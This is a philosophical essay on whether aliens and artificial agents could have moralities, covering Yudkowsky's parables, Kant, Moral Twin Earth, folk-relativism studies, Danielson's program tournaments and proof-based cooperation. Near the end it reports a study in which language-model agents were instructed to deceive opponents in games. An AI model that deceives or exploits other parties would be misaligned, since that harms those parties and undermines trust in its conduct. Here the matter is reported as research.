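Yudkowsky nevertheless denies that they are arguing about morality. He uses "p-right" for whatever the Pebblesorters seek. Making a heap of 13 is p-right, and saving a child is right. A well-informed human and a well-informed Pebblesorter could accept both statements, because the human can do arithmetic and the Pebblesorter can learn what people mean by "right". They differ only in what they care about, so they might well fight over a gravel pit without either having a false belief about what is right.

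The parable is also a warning about AI. The Pebblesorters are confident that any sufficiently intelligent machine would immediately recognize which heaps are correct, so they don't worry about what goals their machines will have.

### The Space Cannibals

Pebblesorters are so strange that it is easy to say they have no morality. The Space Cannibals are more like us. They come from *Is Morality Given?*, a dialogue between two characters, Subhan and Obert, neither of whom represents Yudkowsky's position.

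Subhan imagines aliens whose ancestors were carnivores and ate one another. They have a strong sense of honour and never kill anyone they have promised not to kill. They also sign vengeance contracts with private assassination companies, which gives everyone some protection. Apart from that, they think killing is fun. When one of them has to die for driving through a traffic light, the others bid for the right to tear out his throat. Subhan says no fact or argument could convince them that murder is wrong.

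Obert insists that they are mistaken. But when Subhan asks where the mistake is, Obert can only guess that they started from a bad axiom. Subhan asks how he knows that humans don't have the bad axiom. Subhan also points out that love looks very much like a product of natural selection, so if morality had nothing to do with human nature, it would be a remarkable coincidence that love turned out to be good.

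Yudkowsky's account of "right" avoids both difficulties. There is no coincidence, because the word refers to things that human beings evolved to care about. The cannibals need not have a bad axiom about what is right, because they aren't trying to find out what is right. On this account, it is wrong for a cannibal to kill a stranger for fun, and he need not dispute it. The cannibals could learn exactly which killings we call wrong and why, and agree that we were using the word correctly, but they would go on killing because wrongness in that sense doesn't matter to them.

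### A private standard?

The obvious objection is that this makes morality the private standard of one species. A Pebblesorter philosopher could write the same essays with "right" and "p-right" swapped, and would conclude that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans. When Yudkowsky says that humans are better than Pebblesorters, he seems to mean only that humans meet human standards better.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the standard is not about humans. The question of whether anyone is suffering makes no reference to our species, just as the question of whether 13 is prime makes no reference to Pebblesorters. They say that if Yudkowsky is a relativist about morality because Pebblesorters ignore it, then he must also be a relativist about prime numbers because most humans ignore those. They add that there is no neutral position from which to choose. Someone who asks whether she *should*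 do what is right or what is p-right is already using a human word to ask a human question. Yudkowsky says that even if a great light in the sky ordered us to kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey it.

Critics answer that one could defend anything this way. Suppose a spaceship returns from a journey that took five years by clocks on Earth and one year by clocks on board. We could define "time" as time measured on Earth and say that the crew are really talking about "s-time". Then nobody would have to admit that time is relative, but the physics would be the same.

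The critics seem to be right about the label. Yudkowsky explains well how moral judgments can be true and stay true when people change their minds, but he doesn't explain, or claim to explain, why a Pebblesorter should take any notice of them. Whether that makes him a relativist depends on which of these two questions a person was worried about.

His view has a more serious problem with disagreements among humans. He hopes that humans with healthy brains share enough psychology to be talking about the same thing when they use moral words. But suppose Wong is right that several human moralities are equally adequate, and that no further argument would bring the Chinese mother and her daughter to agree about the letter. Then "wrong" might refer to different things when each of them uses it. They would be talking past each other like a human and a Pebblesorter, but hardly anyone who overheard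 their quarrel would describe it that way.

### Kant's law for every rational being

Kant wanted a morality that was not limited to one species. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only humans. He meant this at least partly literally. He believed that other planets had inhabitants, and in his *Anthropology* (1798) he imagined rational beings elsewhere who could not think without speaking their thoughts aloud. He doubted that they could live together in peace unless they were all as pure as angels.

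For Kant, the moral law comes from reason, so it applies to anyone who can reason. In one version of the law, we must act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. If everyone made false promises whenever they needed money, nobody would believe a promise, so a person who borrows money this way relies on other people not doing the same. The Space Cannibals would easily pass this test. In another version, we must never treat a rational being merely as a means to our own ends. Someone who kills a stranger for fun does this, so the cannibals violate a law that binds them as much as it binds us. On this view they have a morality, and part of it is mistaken. The law also permits the Pebblesorters to sort pebbles but forbids them to bomb their neighbours over the results.

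Yudkowsky thinks no argument would persuade every possible mind. A mind that wanted only to make paperclips, for example, would not be moved by moral arguments. This does not quite refute Kant, since a moral law can bind someone who will never be persuaded of it, just as a proof can be valid even if some people can't follow it. But Kant also thought that reason alone could move a person to act, and he needs to show what mistake a cannibal makes by ignoring the moral law. The cannibal might be willing to live in a world where everyone kills for fun, even at some risk to himself. Kant can reply that rational beings have a worth that forbids using them this way. The cannibal will then ask why he should believe that, and philosophers still disagree about whether Kant had a good answer.

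Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness and suffering they cause, also have a standard that does not mention human beings. They would count the cannibals' pleasure as well as their victims' deaths. They would have to show only that the standard is correct, not that every rational being must accept it, but they would still face Subhan's question of how they know it is correct.

### Moral Twin Earth

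In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that is a problem for theories like Yudkowsky's. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound other than H₂O. People there call this liquid "water". If we met them, we would not say that they disagreed with us about what water is made of, because their word would refer to something else.

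On *Moral Twin Earth*, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They decide what to do by asking what is right, they blame people who do wrong, and they usually consider such questions very important. But they apply the words differently. Suppose human moral judgments generally track which acts have the best consequences, while theirs track certain strict duties. Horgan and Timmons suggest that this could be because people there feel guilt more easily than we do and sympathy less so.

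Now a human and a twin watch someone push a man off a footbridge to save five others. The human calls it right and the twin calls it wrong. Most philosophers who consider the case think that the two really disagree. But if moral words worked like "water", each could be correct about a different property, and the argument would end once they understood what the other meant. Horgan and Timmons aimed their argument at philosophers who thought that "right" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word. Yudkowsky's theory differs from those philosophers' view, but it also implies that the two peoples are talking about different things.

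A conflict account can explain why the human and the twin seem to disagree. Both use "right" to decide whose claims should give way when people's claims conflict, but they propose different rules, much as two villagers might disagree about how to share a well. It is much easier to believe that the Pebblesorters are talking about something else, perhaps because heap sizes have nothing to do with how to treat one another. They use "correct" to guide everything they do, so if guiding action were enough for a shared meaning, they too would seem to disagree with us about what to do.

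This supports the explanation but does not prove it. Like us, the twins presumably care about promises, injuries and children, and these shared concerns might produce the impression of disagreement instead. An even simpler explanation comes from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, who thought that people can disagree in their attitudes without contradicting each other, as when one wants to go to a concert and the other wants to stay at home. The disagreement between the human and the twin may consist only in the human wanting people to push and the twin wanting them not to.

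Theories of how words and thoughts get their meaning do not settle the matter either. Dogramaci reviews several of them in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (2021). Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street interpret people so that as many of their beliefs as possible come out true. If we interpret the Space Cannibals this way, we will not translate any of their words as "morally permissible", because too many of their beliefs about killing would then be false. Robert Williams instead interprets people so that they come out as rational as possible, and argues that there is then real moral disagreement. Dogramaci criticises both approaches and defends the common-sense view that there are moral facts to disagree about.

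### What people say about extraterrestrials

Philosophers' reactions to such cases may not be typical. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) reports six studies with ordinary participants. In one example, a man tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. One judge thinks this is wrong and another thinks it is permissible. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken.

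The judge who approved of the stabbing could be from the participants' own culture, from an isolated tribe of warriors, or from an extraterrestrial species called Pentars, who have no interest in love or friendship and want there to be more pentagons in the universe. When both judges shared the participants' culture, participants tended to say that one of them had to be wrong. The more a judge's culture or way of life differed from their own, the more willing they were to say that both could be correct.

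Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, proposed an explanation in *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. He thinks people turn towards relativism to the extent that they seriously engage with other perspectives. Their age or personality could lead them to do so, or an experimenter could, by asking them to imagine a Pentar.

The results also fit Yudkowsky's view surprisingly well. If a Pentar's word for "permissible" means something like "harmless to pentagons", the Pentar and the human can both be correct, because they are talking about different things. But Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe reported in 2018 that people sometimes say both that two speakers disagree about a moral question and that neither has to be incorrect. This counts against the idea that participants thought the speakers meant different things. It also weakens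 the argument from Moral Twin Earth, because it suggests that an impression of disagreement is not good evidence that the two sides contradict each other.

Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, argue instead that people are objectivists about harmful acts they consider unjust. They repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but they also found signs that participants thought the alien or exotic judge had misunderstood the act. Someone who believes that a Pentar doesn't know what stabbing does to a human may excuse the Pentar's answer without being a relativist.

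According to a summary by Moss (2025), studies going back to 2008 suggest that individuals treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative. Their answers also depend on how much agreement they think there is and on the social distance that Sarkissian and colleagues varied. So common sense is not simply for or against fixed values. Even if it were, a survey could show only what people mean by moral words, not whether the Space Cannibals have a reason to stop.

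### What would count as an alien morality

In the descriptive sense, any code that the aliens accept as their morality is one. The other accounts are more selective:

| Account | Pebblesorters' rules about heaps | Space Cannibals' code |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Not a morality | Not a morality, though it overlaps with ours |
| Kant | A permissible pastime, not a moral law | A morality that is partly mistaken |
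| Conflict account | A shared goal, not a morality | A morality for those whom oaths and contracts protect |

After the Pebblesorters' nuclear war, countries became reluctant to endorse or condemn large heaps openly, because doing so easily led to fighting. The Pebblesorters probably consider this reluctance mere diplomacy. Oddly, the conflict account implies that it comes closer to being a morality than the pebble sorting they live for.

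The Space Cannibals' code is a borderline case of a morality under the same account. A cannibal with plenty of money and many sworn friends is fairly safe, but one with neither has no protection, and the code gives no weight to his wish to stay alive. It also doesn't protect humans until the cannibals have promised them something.

Much of the dispute over these verdicts is only about the word "morality". Yudkowsky recommends replacing a troublesome word with what it stands for. If he and a conflict theorist do this, they can give the same description of the cannibals, including what the cannibals enjoy, which promises they keep and which arguments won't persuade them, and would disagree only about whether to call the cannibals' oaths "morality".

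Other disagreements would remain. Kant thinks the cannibals have a reason to stop killing even if they care about nothing that killing damages, and Yudkowsky does not. Another disagreement, a practical one, is about how much the cannibals' own values should count. The cannibals might offer to swear an oath to spare humanity if we let them execute our condemned murderers in their usual way. A conflict theorist would at least consider the offer, because she has to give some weight to what the cannibals want. Kant would have refused it, because although he supported executing murderers, he insisted that nobody should degrade them in the process.

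## How far a morality among aliens could differ from ours

Nobody has observed an alien. Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) describes five decades of searching for signs of other civilisations as fruitless, and nobody has found clear evidence of one since. Any argument about how aliens would treat one another therefore rests on theory and on life on Earth, where we know of only one species with moral codes.

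A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked whether an intelligent species could have radically different moral values, and Greenberg (2011) answered that it depends on what morality is. If moral judgments reflect standards that bind all rational beings, every rational species would share those standards. If the judgments instead reflect how members of a group negotiate their relations, they could vary with the species. Conflict accounts are closer to the second view, but they allow for a good deal of agreement between species, because beings with nothing else in common may still have the same things to negotiate.

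### What beings need in order to have a morality

If a code is a morality only when it manages conflicts between its parties' values, a morality requires at least two parties whose values conflict somewhere. Alexander (1985), in *Evolution and moral systems*, observes that moral philosophers tend to imagine societies in which concern for everybody's welfare has replaced conflicts of interest. On a conflict account, a society that reached this ideal would have little for a morality to manage.

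The parties must also be able to learn rules, follow them when they would rather not, and enforce them. It is unclear how much understanding this takes. Alexander notes that moral systems may be uniquely human if we count only rules that their followers consciously understand and deliberately apply.

Finally, the parties need something to gain from a settlement. The strong thesis doesn't strictly require this, since a code could give weight to babies and others who have nothing to offer. But beings who did not already care about one another would be unlikely to keep following rules that brought them nothing, so a morality needs this condition to develop and last among them.

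These conditions do not include love or families. The blog post *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?* criticises the philosopher Erik Wielenberg for tying the ability to perceive moral truth to a history of pair bonding and shared childcare, because humans might then be the only species that has it. Under a conflict account, beings that hatch from eggs and never meet their parents could have a morality, as long as somebody teaches them the rules.

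In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. It would remember what it had done and feel dissatisfied whenever a passing impulse, such as hunger, had won out over its social instincts, which are always present. With language, the community could tell each member how to act, and habit would strengthen obedience. This explains how a being could come to feel bound by a rule, but to know what a community's rules would be about, we have to know what its members would otherwise fight over.

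### Solitary hunters

Some intelligent aliens might be hunters who each roam a large territory and rarely meet. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book of speculation about extraterrestrial life, suggests that very solitary creatures, such as intelligent octopuses, might have no notion of truth or reciprocity, because they would never have had to deal seriously with one another.

The prisoner's dilemma at the well supports this guess. Each neighbour got 3 if both were honest and 1 if both cheated, while a cheat got 5 from an honest partner. Suppose two hunters face these payoffs whenever they meet, and each stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats for ever after. Let *w* be the chance, after each meeting, that they will meet again. Over all their meetings, an honest hunter can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points, and one who cheats from the start can expect 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty does at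 least as well when

> 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which means that *w* must be at least 1/2. If the chance of another meeting is only one in ten, honesty brings about 3.3 points and cheating about 5.1, so an agreement between the hunters would not hold without a penalty, and there is nobody around to impose one.

Intelligent aliens that lived alone, as tigers and octopuses do, would still gain by not fighting over hunting grounds. Tigers leave scent marks around their territories, and other tigers often keep out. But a tiger that keeps out because it fears injury isn't following a rule. Octopuses would have more trouble passing on rules, because the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch and so can't teach her young anything.

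Freitas imagines that such hunters might have a "love thyself, help thyself" morality. On the view that morality manages conflicts between values, this would not count as a morality. If the hunters learned to recognise borders as binding and to act together against trespassers, they would have a very small morality. It would cover territory, violence and perhaps mating, but would not need rules about loyalty or sharing food.

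### A colony with one goal

The members of an alien colony might care only that the colony thrives. The biologist T. H. Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays*, wrote of the beehive that "Each bee has its duty and none has any rights." As long as the colony's members agreed about the facts, they would need timetables and signals but could do without moral rules, like other beings with identical values.

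However, "that my colony should thrive" is an agent-relative value. Two colonies that want the same meadow are in conflict, just as Charles V and Francis I were when they both wanted Milan. In *What Can We Reasonably Predict Concerning Alien Religion and Ethics?*, the philosopher Kelly Smith thinks that if ants became capable of interstellar communication, either they would abandon the hive system or the hives themselves would become agents and deal with other hives. In the second case, the parties to a morality would be whole colonies. Their morality would have to regulate borders, raids and treaties, and a single worker might matter no more in it than a fingernail does in ours.

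Real honeybees are less united than this. Workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and most workers in a hive are half-sisters, because the queen mates with many drones. If she mates with ten, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son, 0.25 to a son of the queen, and on average 0.15 to another worker's son. In evolutionary terms, each worker does best if she lays eggs and the others do not, and workers do eat one another's eggs. Intelligent bees whose wishes followed their genetic interests would need a rule about who may reproduce.

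### Long-lived social individuals

A species whose members live together for a thousand years, remember one another and want different things would meet all the conditions. If two of them had a 95% chance of meeting again after each meeting, each would earn an average of 60 points by being honest and only 24 by cheating. Many of their agreements would therefore need no penalty.

Aliens who lived for many centuries would need rules about promises, possessions and violence, as we do. They would also have some problems that we avoid by dying sooner. Human land passes to new owners when the old ones die, but the first generation of these aliens could keep all the land for centuries while the young had nowhere to live, so they would need rules about giving up property. They might also want promises to expire, so that a foolish vow made at twenty did not still bind someone at nine hundred.

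Grudges would also do more harm. Suppose one of them cheats by mistake and the other never trusts him again. They can expect 19 more meetings, and in each they will both get 1 point instead of 3, so each loses 38 points because of the mistake. Forgiveness would probably be a large part of such beings' morality.

### Bees that kill their brothers

Even if two species both need a morality, their rules may differ. Darwin doubted that an intelligent social animal would acquire exactly our moral sense. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees kill drones and queens kill rival queens, and Darwin thought these instincts had developed because they served the community.

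The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely want a milder way to control population. Darwin doubted this because human beings had often done so by killing baby girls. The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that Darwin's theory reversed social duty. Darwin answered that she had overlooked that the bees' instincts served the good of their community.

Sidgwick seems to have the better argument. Evolution may have given the bees one solution to overpopulation, but intelligent bees could still look for others. Some human societies killed infants, while others limited births or found more food, and the bees could consider those options too.

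On a conflict account, it also matters what the brothers want. If a drone cares only about the hive, he may go to his death willingly, and there is no conflict to manage. If he wants to live, a code that gives no weight to his wish is not a morality for him, however sacred his sisters consider it, though it could still be a morality among the sisters. So the bees show that a species could sincerely believe in a duty that horrifies us, but human societies have also faced the problem behind that duty.

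### Ruse and Wilson's aliens

In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson draw a more radical conclusion than Darwin did. They argue that moral beliefs grow out of *epigenetic rules*, inherited tendencies in mental development that make people favour some choices over others. For example, children raised closely together before about age six rarely desire each other sexually as adults, even if they are unrelated, as on Israeli kibbutzim. Ruse and Wilson think this aversion evolved because inbred children are more often sickly, and that societies then turned it into an incest taboo.

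A species with a different history would have different tendencies. Ruse and Wilson find it easy to imagine intelligent aliens who consider it highly moral to practise cannibalism and incest, kill their parents, love darkness and decay, and eat one another's faeces. They conclude that nobody can translate one species' ethical code into another's.

The incest example supports part of this. A species whose inbred offspring were healthy would have had no reason to evolve the aversion, and its members might find our taboo baffling. But most of the items on Ruse and Wilson's list are practices, and a practice that seems strange to us can solve a problem we share. Young termites get the microbes they need to digest wood by eating the faeces of older termites. If termites had a morality, feeding faeces to the young would be part of looking after children, and a human parent could understand that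 without wanting to do the same.

Ruse and Wilson's explanation of human cooperation also counts against their conclusion. They attribute it to natural selection for helping relatives and for returning favours, and neither depends on descent from apes that lived on the savanna. They suggest that philosophers' emphasis on fairness is a result of returning favours. If so, we should expect something like fairness wherever intelligent beings trade favours, though the trades might be very unlike ours.

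In *Building blocks of morality*, Ruse (2020) imagines people who must manage conflicts like ours but feel that they ought to hate their neighbours, as the American statesman John Foster Dulles felt about the Russians during the Cold War. They know that their neighbours feel obliged to hate them back, so they negotiate and get along. Ruse uses the example to argue against objective moral truths. It also shows that beings could manage their conflicts without thinking that they should love one another, although I expect they would need more guards to do so.

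### Richards's reply

The historian of science Robert Richards argues in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* that Ruse and Wilson's scenario is impossible. He agrees that human morality evolved, much as Darwin thought, but holds that our moral judgments are still objective and bind everyone. He also argues that we cannot coherently conceive of an alien moral system that differs fundamentally from ours.

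Richards's earlier article *Justification Through Biological Faith* (1986), which is about human beings, suggests how one might defend this. He counts an act as moral if the agent means to act out of regard for the community's welfare. Evolution supplies this concern, which he calls the "moral syntax", and culture supplies the "moral semantics", which includes who belongs to the community and what is good for it. An Inca priest who sacrifices a virgin every year for the sake of his people can therefore be acting morally, even if the sacrifice does them no good. But if people gave up altruism and called "if it feels good, do it" their highest principle, they would be moral in name only.

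Under this definition, no alien morality could be fundamentally different from ours, because any species that cares about its community's welfare has our syntax and any other species has no morality. That is a conclusion about how to use the word "morality", not about what we would find on another planet. The definition also excludes very little behaviour. The sisters in Darwin's example kill their brothers for the good of the hive, so they pass Richards's test as easily as the Inca priest does. Ruse and Wilson's cannibals would also pass if they ate one another for the common good.

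So the two sides may disagree less about what aliens might do than about whether any moral judgment binds every species. A conflict account can't settle that question. It is also open to the same criticism, because by its definition every alien morality manages conflicts. To make the account informative, its defenders have to show that the conflicts, or the rules for dealing with them, would resemble ours.

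### Promises, possession and violence

*Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* proposes a test for anyone who makes contact with aliens. We could ask them for the value of pi, and also whether one should tell the truth, keep promises and be just. The paper suggests that the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, may be as universally true as the theory of relativity.

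Any species of cooperating individuals would arguably need at least a few of our rules. If they can injure one another, each will want some limit on violence. If they use scarce things that others can take, they will waste much of their effort guarding these things unless they have rules of possession. If one has to do her part of a joint task first, she needs some assurance that the other will then do his part, and a rule about keeping promises provides it.

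But each step depends on facts about the species. Beings who could regrow an arm overnight might treat cutting one off as a prank. Those who lived on sunlight would have little use for a rule against stealing food, but might treat standing in someone's light as theft. Kant's imaginary aliens, who cannot think without speaking their thoughts aloud, could hardly make a false promise, but they could still change their minds, so they would have some use for rules about promises.

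The argument also establishes less about the content of an alien morality than it may seem to. Two species can both have a rule against killing but disagree about whom it protects. The Space Cannibals' rule, for instance, protects only those to whom they have sworn an oath.

Evidence from human societies doesn't help much in predicting alien moralities. Curry and his colleagues found that people approve of cooperation almost everywhere, but all the societies they studied count as a single case because they consist of one species with the same ancestors and much the same emotions. Other animals offer some independent evidence about the problems morality addresses, since unrelated species have evolved ways of sharing territory and avoiding fights, but they offer very little about moral rules.

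All advanced alien species might also converge on a single morality, but one that most humans would reject. In *The ethics of ET*, the philosopher Mulgan considers why we see no sign of advanced civilisations if life is common. One possibility is that objective values exist, and that any civilisation able to spread across the galaxy would discover them and decide to stay at home as a result. It might learn that it should leave the universe alone, or even that nothing is worth doing. Mulgan admits that the idea is very speculative.

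### When species meet

A species' moral code might not cover outsiders. Darwin noted that social animals extend their sympathy only to members of their own community, and a whole species could do the same. If two species met, each might forbid violence and theft among its own members but have no rule about how to treat the other.

In the 1950s the American lawyer Andrew Haley proposed that when we meet aliens, we should treat them as they wish to be treated. He called this principle *metalaw*. He thought the Golden Rule was dangerous between species because it assumes that others want what we want.

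Suppose visitors arrive from a cold, dark world whose air contains no oxygen. Their hosts follow the Golden Rule and give them a warm, bright room full of fresh air, which kills them. Under Haley's metalaw, which says to treat others as they want to be treated, the hosts would first have asked what the visitors wanted, and would have given them a cold, dark room with oxygen-free air. A defender of the Golden Rule can rightly say that it already tells us to ask, since we would like others to ask what we want, but Haley's version makes this harder to forget.

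Metalaw works here because the hosts lose little by giving the visitors what they want. Suppose instead that both species need water from the same lake, which can supply 100 units a year. The hosts want 80 and the visitors want 60. If each species acts only on its own wishes, they will demand 140 units in total. If both follow metalaw, the hosts leave 60 for the visitors and take 40, while the visitors leave 80 for the hosts and take 20. Both get less than they want, even though 40 units stay in the lake. If only the hosts follow metalaw, the visitors can ask for all 100 units and get them.

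The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan developed Haley's idea into a longer set of rules in a 1970 book. Under his rules, nobody may demand the impossible, no species has to bring about its own destruction, each may defend itself, and all must keep their agreements. These sensible limits would stop the visitors from demanding all the water if the hosts would die of thirst, but they don't determine how to divide the lake when both species could survive on less than they want. The two species would have to bargain or agree on a standard of fairness, and visitors who could cross interstellar space would probably be in the stronger position.

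According to Freitas, Fasan also suggested that the ultimate immoral act is for one intelligent being to "inflict entropy" on another, that is, to increase its disorder. Freitas hoped to build a universal ethics on this idea, in which lying is wrong because it fills the listener with useless information. The standard has the advantage of not mentioning any species. But living things keep themselves in order by creating disorder around them, so hosts and visitors would both be inflicting entropy on something, and measuring how much would not settle who should have the water.

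Metalaw also has to specify whose wishes count. Suppose the visitors are a hive, and its spokesman says the hive wishes its workers to keep cleaning the ship's reactor until they die. One of the workers then asks the hosts for shelter. Haley's rule requires the hosts to treat the visitors as the visitors wish, but the hive and the worker wish for different things.

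## Whether artificial agents can have a morality among themselves

For decades, people have written programs with opposed goals and watched how they deal with one another. An *agent* here is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many recent agents use a *language model*, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

An agent can apply human morality without having a morality of its own. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a simulated rescue vehicle whose user orders it to fetch a victim called John. On the way, it comes near another victim, Sheila. A "utilitarian" version, which scores 100 points for each rescue and loses 100 for each death, turns aside for Sheila, and John's deadline passes before it can reach him. A "dutiful" version fetches John first and then picks up a third victim, Max. Both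 versions apply human moral ideas to a conflict between human beings, in which the vehicle has no claim of its own.

Rules can also govern agents, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) includes such rules in its definition of an agent society. The platform that hosts the agents decides what they may do and see, how to settle their conflicts and what happens to violators. The paper compares these rules to a social contract, whose terms people accept in order to live together. But an agent with no say in the rules and no way to leave has not accepted them, and is more like a person obeying an occupying army.

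On the view that morality is the management of conflicts between values, artificial agents have a morality among themselves only if their own values conflict and they manage those conflicts by rules they maintain themselves.

### Danielson's tournaments

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson ran tournaments between computer programs to test David Gauthier's claim that self-interested agents do better if they are willing to cooperate with others who are also willing.

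The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already held tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that Danielson considered this mere selfishness, since Tit for Tat cooperates for the sake of later rounds. Danielson wanted programs that would cooperate in a single meeting with nothing to gain afterwards, so he let each program read the other's code before moving.

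A *conditional cooperator*, the program Gauthier's theory recommends, cooperates with those that will cooperate with it and defects against the rest. To do this, it needs to read the other program's rule and work out what that program will do when they meet. A record of past behaviour would not be enough, because the other program might treat different partners differently.

Danielson thought he could improve on the conditional cooperator with his *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates only with programs that would defect if it defected. Philipps compares the two to merchants. The conditional cooperator charges every customer a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator charges a fair price only to customers who bargain.

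With the payoffs of the two neighbours at the well, each program in the left-hand column would score as follows:

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
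| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator scores highest only because it exploits programs that always cooperate. Gauthier called it a "moral monster". Danielson replied that cooperating with those programs also helps the programs that exploit them. Suppose a quarter of a population always cooperates, a quarter always defects and the rest are conditional cooperators. The programs that always cooperate then average 2.25 points, and the defectors average 2. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, the average for programs that always cooperate falls to 0.75. If low scorers die out, these programs will soon be gone, and the defectors will then get only 1 point from any opponent.

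This is like killing all the rabbits in a field to starve the foxes. Philipps thinks nobody would accept such reasoning about real people, and the strong thesis supports him. A rule of exploiting anyone who won't retaliate gives no weight to what trusting agents want. At best it is a morality among those who can retaliate, and Hume's powerless creatures would get nothing from it. Tournament results don't show this fault because they measure only points.

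Programs that read each other can also get stuck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that two programs will probably loop for ever if each is supposed to do the opposite of the other. Philipps finds a similar problem with two reciprocal cooperators, since neither can safely commit itself first. Danielson managed to write an approximate version of a reciprocal cooperator that cooperates with its own copies. Philipps suggests that, by default, two players with the same rule should cooperate whenever it leaves the matter open.

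Success also depends on the game. In the contest between the two herdsmen over a pasture, where fighting is the worst outcome for both, a bully does well by being tough with soft opponents and giving in to tough ones. Danielson expects less of such models in his later encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, than he did in his book. When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, infinitely many strategies are stable once enough agents use them. He calls each of these a feasible moral norm and says that choosing among them is the harder task.

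### Cooperation by proof

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied an even simpler program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

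Later programs look for a proof instead. FairBot, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to have to wait for the other, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem gets them out of the circle. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs cooperate. Each would find it and therefore cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" would be true.
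2. The logical system that the programs use can carry out the first step itself. So it can prove that *if* "both cooperate" is provable, then it is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever such a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each program finds it and cooperates.

A real program has to stop searching at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length, and two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Nobody can exploit this program, because its logical system proves only true statements. At the well, an opponent could get 3 points from it by cooperating but never 5.

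These programs can keep an agreement without the penalty or bad conscience that the two neighbours needed. However, the proof shows only that they can reach an outcome both prefer to mutual defection. It gives them no way to choose a fair agreement when several would be better for both.

Agents rarely know one another's code completely, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only probabilities about which program they face. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, better information increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much developed when successful programs spread.

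Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could play such games. They first showed the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code.

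They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play on its behalf. After every ten rounds of play, each side could read the other's latest program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The honest agents lost points to the other two kinds, but not many.

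Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agents would take over if successful ones multiplied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In the Coin Game, where players gather coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever the other player takes one of theirs, agents that simply maximized their own score took over. Interests clashed in both games. But the researchers had told the honest agents to be honest, so the experiment tests whether honesty can survive, not whether agents would come up with it.

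### Norms in groups of language models

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported that populations of language models can arrive at shared conventions without anyone in charge. They used a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, each picks a name for something, and both succeed if the names match. An agent loses nothing by switching names if its partners switch too. The game is therefore one of pure coordination, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and there is no conflict of interests for the convention to manage.

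Work that began in 2024 used games in which the agents' interests conflict. In a donation game, an agent can give something up so that another gains more, and each does best by receiving gifts and making none. In GovSim, a simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, language models shared a fishery that would collapse if they caught too much. Each agent had a reason to catch more and let the others hold back. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another simulation, in which agents developed norms about punishing those who fail to punish. These norms also address a conflict, because punishing others usually leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent does better if another does it.

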